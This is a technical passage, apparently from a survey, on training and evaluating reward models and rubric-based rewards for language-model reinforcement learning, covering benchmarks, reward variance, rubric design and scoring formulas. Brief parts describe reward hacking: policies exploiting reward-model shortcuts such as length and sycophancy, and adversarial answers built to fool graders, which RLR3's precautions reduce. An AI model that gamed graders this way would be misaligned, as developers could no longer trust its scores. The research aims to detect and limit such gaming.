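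These arbitrary constants don't affect GRPO, because it first subtracts the group's mean score. But they matter to a developer who wants to discard every answer below some standard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the lack of a trustworthy threshold as a main weakness of scalar models, and adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to some training pairs to tie the scores to absolute quality.

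### What a single score leaves out

If 60 of 100 raters prefer reply A to reply B, the gap between the two reward scores that best fits their choices is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters found the replies almost equally good or 60 strongly wanted a short answer (A) and 40 strongly wanted a detailed one (B). Training on these scores pushes the policy towards A in both cases, which in the second case is a poor result for the 40 raters who wanted detail.

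One remedy is to predict more than one number for each output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has the model assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, so a divided group of raters can appear as two peaks. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts a mean and a variance, which requires some extra coarse labels because comparisons alone don't determine them. Both methods can show that raters disagreed, but a developer who trains a policy still has to decide whose preference should win.

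Comparisons also don't record why a rater preferred an answer, for example because it was safer, shorter or more polite. Some developers therefore collect separate ratings for attributes such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity, and train a model to predict each one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that such ratings are much scarcer than comparisons, and that models trained on them alone tend to score less accurately. They trained a single network on both kinds of data, and each kind improved the predictions made from the other.

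Without the raters' reasons, a reward model can learn to reward any trait that happens to accompany the preferred outputs. If raters mostly chose careful answers and careful answers were mostly long, the model can reduce its loss by rewarding length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls these traits shortcuts. Its main examples are length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A less obvious example is an association between a topic, such as food, and positive sentiment, regardless of what the text says about the topic.

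Shortcuts are hard to notice because they work on data from the same source as the training pairs. Long answers are usually preferred in the held-out pairs too, so a model that rewards length looks accurate until it is tested on prompts for which the best answer is short. Correcting for one known shortcut may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that learns separate scores for quality and length, using prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. The policy's answers still got worse during training, as scored by a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement.

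### Reward models that write before they score

A generative reward model writes a judgement in words, and a program extracts a score or preference from the text. The simplest version is an ordinary language model prompted to compare two answers without being trained as a judge. According to *RightDiff* (2026), such models have broad knowledge but tend to use style as a shortcut because they follow no structured procedure. Most recent methods therefore train the judge.

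*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model reads a prompt and any number of answers. It writes principles for judging answers to that prompt, critiques each answer against them, and then scores each one from 1 to 10. For the patient with the tight chest, it might write that urgency matters most and that the reply shouldn't claim a diagnosis. Rubrics also grade answers against written criteria, but the developer fixes the criteria before grading starts.

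A preliminary experiment suggests how much the principles matter. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles and score answers with them, then kept only the principles that had led to the correct verdict. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the open model Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o's score changed far less, from 76.1% without principles to 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with the filtered ones. Because the filter used the correct verdicts, the filtered results show what a model could achieve if it could find good principles unaided.

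To teach the model to find them, Liu and colleagues checked its judgements against preference data. They first sampled many judgements, discarded the ones that picked the wrong answer, and dropped the questions that the model always got right. They fine-tuned the model on what remained. Then they trained it with GRPO, giving it +1 when its highest score went to the preferred answer and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on the verdict, so it doesn't ensure that the written critique is sound. For the fine-tuning stage, they had also tried telling the model which answer was best, but it sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

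The main advantage of a generative model is that extra computation can improve its judgements. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM generates different principles and critiques each time, so a developer can sample several judgements and add up the scores. Eight judgements on a scale of 1 to 10 give totals from 8 to 80, which can separate answers that a single judgement would leave tied. A second, scalar model can also estimate which critiques are reliable, so that the poor ones are excluded from the total. Liu and colleagues sampled up to 32 judgements per question and report that this could improve results more than switching to a larger model, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

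It is less clear whether a model that writes before scoring produces better rewards than one that only outputs a score. DeepSeek also built a scalar Bradley–Terry model of the same size, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for both. The generative model averages 69.9 over four benchmarks and the scalar one 68.6. Without the original RewardBench, which has known contamination problems, the averages are 64.5 and 64.3. The gaps are larger on individual benchmarks. The generative model leads by 11 points on one, and the scalar model leads by 7 on another, which tests whether the answers are correct.

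The results from 2026 are similarly mixed. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), scalar models lead overall, but generative ones do better on mathematical reasoning. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters ranked 69.97% of its pairs correctly, and an untrained judge with 235 billion ranked 69.77%. The scalar model's rankings were much more consistent despite its smaller size, at 57.95% against 16.34%.

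A generative model that ranks answers well may still give poor rewards. *RRC* (2026) trained a generative and a scalar model on the same preference data, starting from the same small language model. The generative one was significantly better at ranking but less suited to supplying scores during reinforcement learning. *RRC* attributes this to a training mismatch, because the generative model learned to state which answer is better, but developers use the probability of that statement as if it measured quality. A generative model's scores can also be too coarse. *Think, then Score* (2026), a study of video grading, found cases in which a generative model gave identical scores to different videos. The paper's own model, which writes its reasoning and then passes it to a separate scoring layer, still gave them different scores.

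A judge that reasons before answering doesn't always produce a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared two kinds of 4-billion-parameter judge, one that reasons first and one that answers immediately. When the judges had no extra training, the reasoning judge produced the better policy. When they were trained, the immediate judge did. The policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, which rates policies by head-to-head comparisons. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. These judges are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

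Some newer designs are meant to use extra computation only where it is useful. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) takes five quick answers from the judge and has it reason at length only if those answers disagree too much. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) distinguishes considering more principles, which a judge may need to do for a matter of taste, from thinking harder about a few, which it may need to do for a proof.

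### How developers test reward models

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons with known answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark of this kind, built from 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and succeeds if the right one gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% on benchmarks that use pairs. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people asked real chatbots, which makes it less likely that a reward model was trained on them.

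The benchmark covers factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, and staying on topic. Malik and colleagues labelled the answers differently in each area. For precise instructions, they used programs to check the constraint. For factuality, they kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, so some of the benchmark's "ground truth" comes from language models' judgments.

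The sixth area, Ties, tests how a reward model scores questions with several correct answers, which ordinary comparisons miss. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct when a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Otherwise, training would teach the policy to prefer one correct colour at least as strongly as it teaches the policy to answer correctly.

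| Model | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The table shows four models from Malik and colleagues' published results: the one with the highest average score, the runner-up and two general-purpose models. The top scorer is a specialised scalar model with only 8 billion parameters. All four had difficulty with precise instructions, which is a reason to check such constraints with a program instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how well current frontier models would judge.

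A benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well the reward model performs in use. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked the best. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

In the second test, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, while a model trained directly on the same kind of preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged about 60.3. Some of the top-scoring reward models did much worse. These had been built from a different starting model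 than the policy, or trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. For example, reward models built on the Instruct version of Llama 3.1, an open language model, worked badly with the Tülu 3 policy, although Instruct and Tülu 3 descend from the same base model. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

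### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Best-of-N sampling only needs the reward model to rank answers correctly, because it picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this is why accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well a policy will learn.

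The argument depends on reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of a policy's outputs and their mean score. Suppose a policy writes one of four replies to a prompt, each equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. Both rank the replies correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. The variance is 0.1125 under the first model and 0.000125 under the second, which is 900 times smaller. The second model barely distinguishes the replies this policy writes, though it may clearly separate good text from bad elsewhere.

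Policy-gradient training raises the probability of an output according to how far its score lies above the average, so the update is tiny if all the likely outputs score almost the same. Razin and colleagues prove that it also stays small, because the limits on how fast it can grow shrink with it. The time needed to improve by a given amount therefore has a lower bound that scales as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3. In the example, a variance 900 times smaller raises that bound almost tenfold, all else being equal. The bound applies to improving the true reward as well as the proxy. They use it to show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong, provided the inaccurate model gives a clearly higher score to some good output that the policy can already produce.

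To test this, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. A strong existing reward model stood in for human preference, which let them measure the "true" reward exactly. They made one reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. Another, trained entirely on comparisons between the policy's own outputs, ranked only 66% of such outputs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. All the scores were on the same overall scale. The policy's true reward improved significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even increased the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

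After one pass of training, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on a standard dataset had a correlation of −0.51, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. The advantage of a high-variance reward model is temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors, so accuracy matters more the longer a developer intends to train.

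The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no reward model is best for training every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from one policy to another. Widely spread scores speed up learning, but accuracy determines whether the policy learns the right thing. The least accurate of the four models had the widest spread, and its score rose fastest during training, but the true reward did not rise to match.

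GRPO complicates the argument because dividing by the group's standard deviation would give both sets of scores in the example the same values, though it would also magnify any grading errors. The policy still learns nothing from a prompt whose scores are all identical, so developers try to avoid such prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves for a basic policy-gradient method that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance, extends the analysis to GRPO, and favours prompts with varied scores. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies a similar idea to rubric scores and adapts the prompts to the policy.

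*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines which scoring mistakes do damage. It shows that an output attracts probability roughly in proportion to its current probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. For a mediocre reply with a probability of 30% and a score 0.2 above average, that product is 0.06. For an excellent reply with a probability of 1% and a score 0.5 above average, it is only 0.005. The policy can therefore settle on the mediocre reply and stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre reply a low score would prevent this. Other mistakes hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a reply that the policy almost never writes.

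Shang and colleagues used this to design a version of accuracy that ignores misrankings unlikely to do harm. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the policies' gains better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. For now, the dependable way to find out whether a reward model suits a policy is to do a short training run and have an independent grader score the result.

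The same mechanism affects partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, with constraints such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already met one constraint far more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, both schemes tended to work well. In other cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed because the model met both constraints too rarely to receive any reward.

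## Writing a rubric and turning it into a score

A rubric lists the reasons for preferring an answer, which a comparison leaves out, so the judge only has to decide which of them apply. But someone still has to write criteria that separate good answers from poor ones and choose how to combine the met and unmet criteria into a single score.

### From one constitution to a rubric for each question

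Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method, came between Constitutional AI's single list of principles and the rubrics that developers now write for each prompt. It broke the desired behaviour into small, plain-language rules that developers could combine and use directly as a training reward. Shan and Shao treat all three as the same kind of object. In their account, a constitution sets out what developers expect of any answer before they see the question, and a rubric adapts those expectations to one question.

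Criteria written for each question make a better reward than generic ones. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained on a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than policies trained on a separate rubric for each question. They explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the usual ways of getting it wrong. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on Amazon's internal benchmark for a shopping assistant. A judge using an expert's guideline scored the policy's helpfulness at 58.65 after training on general criteria alone and 67.64 after training on criteria written for each query.

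The same experiment shows why developers keep a general list of criteria. The policy trained only on query-specific criteria developed faults that those criteria didn't cover, such as recommending the same product twice or inventing product IDs. Adding the general criteria back removed most of these faults and left helpfulness at 67.81.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. The models they trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The team then added the same requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

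### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, about 48,000 of them for its 5,000 conversations. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the benchmark reports an overall score and scores on five separate aspects of quality. (Whether the model marks as a physician would is a separate question.) Some criteria earn points and others describe faults that lose points. In this style, the rubric for the patient with the tight chest might gain new weights and a penalty:

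| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get emergency care now | +10 |
| Explains that the tightness could come from the heart | +5 |
| Says that nobody can diagnose the cause over chat | +3 |
| Recommends a medicine without asking about allergies | −8 |

Gunjal and colleagues instead had language models write their rubrics from reference answers. They asked for criteria that were grounded in expert knowledge, covered all the main aspects of quality, reflected how much each aspect mattered, and could each be judged alone. The models labelled every criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common or dangerous error). In the medical set, only 13% of the criteria were pitfalls.

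To find out how much it matters who writes the rubric, they trained copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, varying only the grading method between copies. They then tested the copies on 1,000 other HealthBench questions.

| How the judge graded during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall mark from 1 to 10, with the reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
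| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own, even though the test itself used physicians' criteria. But those rubrics still depended on expert knowledge from the reference answers. A judge given only a reference answer did almost as well as one given only a rubric. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics helped less than supplying a reference. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for those of the much smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct. Adding references raised the score from o3-mini's rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%.

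A model can also find criteria by looking at answers that fail. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled answers from four small models of different sizes, asked a larger model to list every way an answer to the instruction could go wrong, and turned the list into yes/no questions. On a set of 50 instructions, they preferred these checklists 56% of the time and checklists written from the instruction alone 38% of the time. Training on the checklists based on sample answers also worked better on two of three benchmarks and about equally well on the third.

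Zhang, Feng and colleagues instead compared a strong model's answer with the policy's and wrote criteria for whatever the policy had left out. When they wrote criteria from the strong answer alone, the policy's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, fell from 76.5 to 71.1.

### How specific a criterion should be

A criterion is easiest for a judge to apply when it contains the knowledge the judge needs. In *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the instructions for the rubric-writing model contrast "Mentions the capital city of Canada" with "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". With the first wording, the judge has to know the capital, and a judge that gets it wrong will accept the wrong city.

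Zhang, Feng and colleagues call the self-sufficient kind of criterion "constitutive" and the other kind "presupposing". A presupposing criterion might require a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes, while a constitutive one might require the response to attribute the expansion to hydrogen bonding. They compared four judges' verdicts with those of a fifth using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 59 verdicts on presupposing criteria, but kappa was lower on those criteria for all four judges.

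Each criterion should also test only one thing. If a criterion requires an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms, a judge can't correctly mark an answer that does only one of these. Criteria shouldn't overlap either, or an answer will lose points several times for the same mistake. A criterion that names a single fact risks rejecting other correct answers. If several answers are acceptable, the criterion can list them all, such as the three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, and accept any of them.

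A well-worded criterion can still contribute nothing to training. If every answer in a group meets it, it adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the policy and dataset. The instructions in *Chasing the Tail* therefore suggest writing criteria so that the model fails about half of them.

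### Vague questions and invented references

Some questions are too broad for anyone to write a good rubric. A request to "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that no list of specific criteria could cover them. The rubric writer then has to use vague criteria, such as "gives a clear overview", which different judges apply differently.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a language model asked to narrow a question often adds a reference that the original never contained. One user had asked, roughly, what testosterone level is safe in men. The rewritten question asked for the upper limit of the normal range "according to the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline", and the rubric required the exact figure of 916 and an attribution to that guideline. All four of the policy's sample answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no difference in scores to learn from. In other cases,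 the new question referred to a glossary or a complaint email that nobody had supplied, so the rubric author had no facts to work from and wrote criteria that rewarded refusing to answer.

Their method decides what the answer should contain before narrowing the question:

1. Several strong models answer the original question, and a language model extracts the key points from their answers.
2. The model picks one or two key points and writes a realistic scenario that a reader can only resolve by reasoning to them.
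3. A check discards the new question if the scenario gives the answer away, contradicts itself, or no longer leads to the chosen points.
4. The rubric-writing model compares a strong answer with the policy's answer and writes the criteria.
5. A filter keeps only the questions on which the policy passes between 20% and 50% of the time.

The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a morning level of 1,450 ng/dL. The new rubric included criteria for ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of testosterone, and 10 of its 13 criteria distinguished between the policy's answers.

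Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a medium-sized open model that initially scored 71.0 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. Training on rubrics for the original questions lowered the score to 68.6, while training on scenarios without key points raised it to 73.6. The full method reached 76.5, but only 69.7 without the filter that selects questions of suitable difficulty, so filtering mattered about as much as rewriting the questions. Because the model trained only on the narrowed questions, its gain on Arena-Hard is good evidence that the benefit carries over to requests that haven't been rewritten. The model also became slightly worse at following strict formatting instructions.

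### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric usually separates poor answers from good ones without much trouble. Two strong answers may both satisfy every criterion and tie, even though an expert would clearly prefer one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that these ties matter more than mistakes lower down the scale. Their argument starts from a standard result about training that maximises a score while penalising drift from the starting model:

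new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 0.1 by about 1.6, one that scores 0.5 by 12, and one that scores 0.9 by 90, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The policy's output therefore depends mostly on which answers score highest. If the grader ranks those answers badly, the policy learns the wrong thing, even if the grader ranks the rest well. In an idealised model, a grader that ranks only the top 10% correctly can still produce a nearly optimal policy at moderate drift.

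To make a rubric better at separating the strongest answers, one method scores a pool of answers with the current version and takes the two highest. A language model compares them and adds or refines criteria to capture the differences, and the process is repeated several times. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required the response to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

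The table shows the results for health questions. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, which used a mixture of strong models. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Correct rankings of strong answers |
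|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of varied great answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

The figures in the last column fall below the 50% expected by chance because ties count as errors. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so it might favour policies trained on them, but scores also rose on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. Training the same starting model to imitate the great answers directly gave a win rate of only 25.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.300, so the policy evidently learned something from the refined rubrics that imitation did not provide.

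### Setting the weights

Most teams assign weights by rough importance. Zhang, Feng and colleagues give three points to critical criteria and one to optional ones, while Viswanathan and colleagues ask a model for a weight from 0 to 100. Gunjal and colleagues give 1.0 to criteria labeled Essential, 0.7 to Important, 0.3 to Optional and 0.9 to Pitfall.

There is little evidence that the exact weights of criteria matter. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it must anticipate which errors the policy will make. Keeping only the Essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%, so the lesser criteria are worth including, even without carefully chosen weights.

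A developer can also avoid choosing weights by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and a program adds up the points. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall in their experiments, but it hides how the judge weighed the criteria, which makes a strange score harder to investigate.

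### Two formulas for the total

Developers who add up the points mostly use one of two formulas, which differ in how they treat faults. Let E be the points an answer earns, D the penalty points it incurs, P the total positive points in the rubric, and N the total penalty points in the rubric, written as a positive number.

HealthBench score = (E − D) ÷ P

avoided-fault score = (E + N − D) ÷ (P + N)

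The HealthBench formula subtracts points for a fault. The avoided-fault formula, which Yazdani and colleagues use for their baseline, instead awards those points to any answer without the fault, so its scores always lie between 0 and 1. In the rubric for the patient, P is 10 + 5 + 3 = 18 and N is 8.

Suppose one reply tells the patient to go to hospital and admits that it can't diagnose the cause, but recommends a medicine without asking about allergies. It earns 10 and 3 points and loses 8, so its HealthBench score is 5/18, or 0.28. Another reply says only that the tightness could come from the heart. It earns 5 points and loses none, so it also scores 5/18. The avoided-fault formula scores them equally too, giving the careless first reply (13 + 8 − 8) ÷ 26 and the unhelpful second one (5 + 8) ÷ 26, which are both 0.5.

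The formulas agree about the tie because, for any one rubric, each is a linear rescaling of the other:

avoided-fault score = (P × HealthBench score + N) ÷ (P + N)

For this rubric, that means multiplying the HealthBench score by 18/26 and adding 8/26. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the multiplier. Both formulas therefore produce the same values for training, as the table shows for a group of five replies.

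| Reply earns or incurs | HealthBench score | Avoided-fault score | GRPO value with either | GRPO value if negative scores become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10, +5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | +1.55 | +1.83 |
| +10, +3, −8 | 0.28 | 0.50 | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| +5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.45 | −0.91 |
| −8 | −0.44 | 0.00 | −1.52 | −0.91 |

The last column shows the HealthBench scores after clipping, which replaces every negative score with zero. A reply that only recommends a risky medicine then scores the same as an empty reply, so training no longer discourages it more than the empty reply. The avoided-fault formula never produces a negative score, so it doesn't need clipping.

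The choice of formula also matters when a developer adds another reward to the rubric score before GRPO normalises the total. The avoided-fault scores here span a range only 18/26 as wide, so the other reward would have more influence. In a benchmark, an empty reply to this question would score 0 with one formula and 0.31 with the other. Because the conversion between them varies from question to question, average scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

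### Criteria that an answer must meet

Neither formula gives the careless reply a higher score than the unhelpful one, even though only the careless reply gets the patient to hospital. As in the earlier ten-point rubric, a reply can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting minor ones.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by making some criteria compulsory. Its method, RLR3, trains models that answer questions about images. It labels each criterion essential or additional, and cuts the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, the answer keeps its weighted total. If emergency care were essential in the patient's rubric, the reply that earned only +5 would fall to zero and the careless one would keep its 0.5. If avoiding careless prescriptions were essential too, both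 would fall to zero and tie again. Essential criteria therefore suit a short list of failures that no other strength can make up for. With a longer list, every reply in many groups would score zero, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

RLR3 also spreads out scores that are too close together. Suppose three answers transcribe text from an image and score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 for similarity to the original. If all three are above the pass threshold, RLR3 rescales them to 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 before adding up the criteria. This increases the reward for removing the last few errors, but it also makes an answer's score on the criterion depend on the other answers. An answer with a similarity of 0.91 on two essential criteria would get no reward if another answer reached 0.99 on both.

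### Letting code check what code can check

A rubric can mix criteria that need judgement with criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer gives the right time or the right number of objects. RLR3 classifies each criterion separately, whereas developers often treat a whole task as checkable or not. For a checkable criterion, a language model called the extractor copies the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. A judge grades the other criteria.

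These restrictions are meant to stop the extractor and the judge from doing the task for the policy. The extractor never sees the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. Neither model sees the image, because either might work out the right answer from it and credit the policy with something it never wrote. The program may compare only values taken from the answer, so nobody can reduce a complicated judgement to "true" or "false" and call it a programmatic check.

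Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, including some that never reached a conclusion and others built to fool the grader.

| Version of the grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | False positives, no final answer | False positives, adversarial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Targets visible to the extractor | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
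| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The precautions helped on adversarial cases, the kind of answer that a policy may drift towards in training, but a developer who tested only ordinary answers would have seen no difference. Even the full method accepted 18% of the adversarial cases, so it reduces the opportunity for gaming without removing it.

Models trained with RLR3 scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer, depending on the training data. The researchers used those same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint for each method, so all the scores are probably a little high. Chen and colleagues describe a separate result in which training on both checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone.

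A response can also satisfy a program without meeting the criterion the program is supposed to check. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example in which the request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, and one response was a string of garbled fragments in several languages. The program gave it 100 out of 100 and the judge gave it 0. Viswanathan and colleagues average the two scores when both are available. On FollowBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints, the average worked better than either score alone, but when they started from a model without instruction training, leaving out the programs gave better results.

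### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues deal with ties by replacing the sum. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows item response theory from educational testing, where two pupils with the same number of correct answers may differ in ability because they got different questions right. It assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality, z, and that the probability of meeting a criterion rises with it:

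P(criterion met) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z = b, so the difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a measures how sharply the criterion separates answers above that level from answers below it. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps adjusting as the policy changes. Starting from the assumption that most values of z lie near zero, the program then finds the value that best fits an answer's verdicts and uses it as the reward.

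For example, a rubric might have an easy, a medium and a hard criterion with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, equal points and a discrimination of 1, and the starting distribution for z might have a standard deviation of 1. Two answers that each meet two of the three criteria get the same total. But the estimated quality is 0.34 for the answer that misses only the hard criterion and 0.25 for the one that misses only the easy one, because missing an easy criterion is stronger evidence against an answer than missing a hard one.

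This method solves a different problem from compulsory criteria. The estimate ignores the points the rubric's author assigned and depends only on what each verdict indicates about overall quality, so a criterion doesn't get extra influence just because meeting it could save the patient's life. The model also assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, which is doubtful when they conflict, as thoroughness and brevity do.

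Yazdani and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on the ordinary total, measuring the average share of criteria met on four datasets. Their method scored 1.7 points higher with the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, 0.1 higher with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 lower with Qwen3.5-2B. Each result comes from one training run, so it is unclear whether the method generally trains better policies.

The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of judging. Since the model estimates how informative each criterion will be, it can choose which ones to send to the judge. With half the criteria, the policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. Ordinary GRPO scored 2.3 points lower when half the criteria were chosen at random. Judging was the slowest part of training, and halving it shortened each training step by 24% to 29% on the two datasets where this was measured.

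### How rubric rewards compare with other scores

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with the simplest use of a judge, a direct mark from 1 to 10, often called a Likert score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on their medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best rubric method beat direct Likert scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 0.200 to 0.262 would count as 31%. The rubric method also had a small but consistent advantage over a judge that could see the reference answer.

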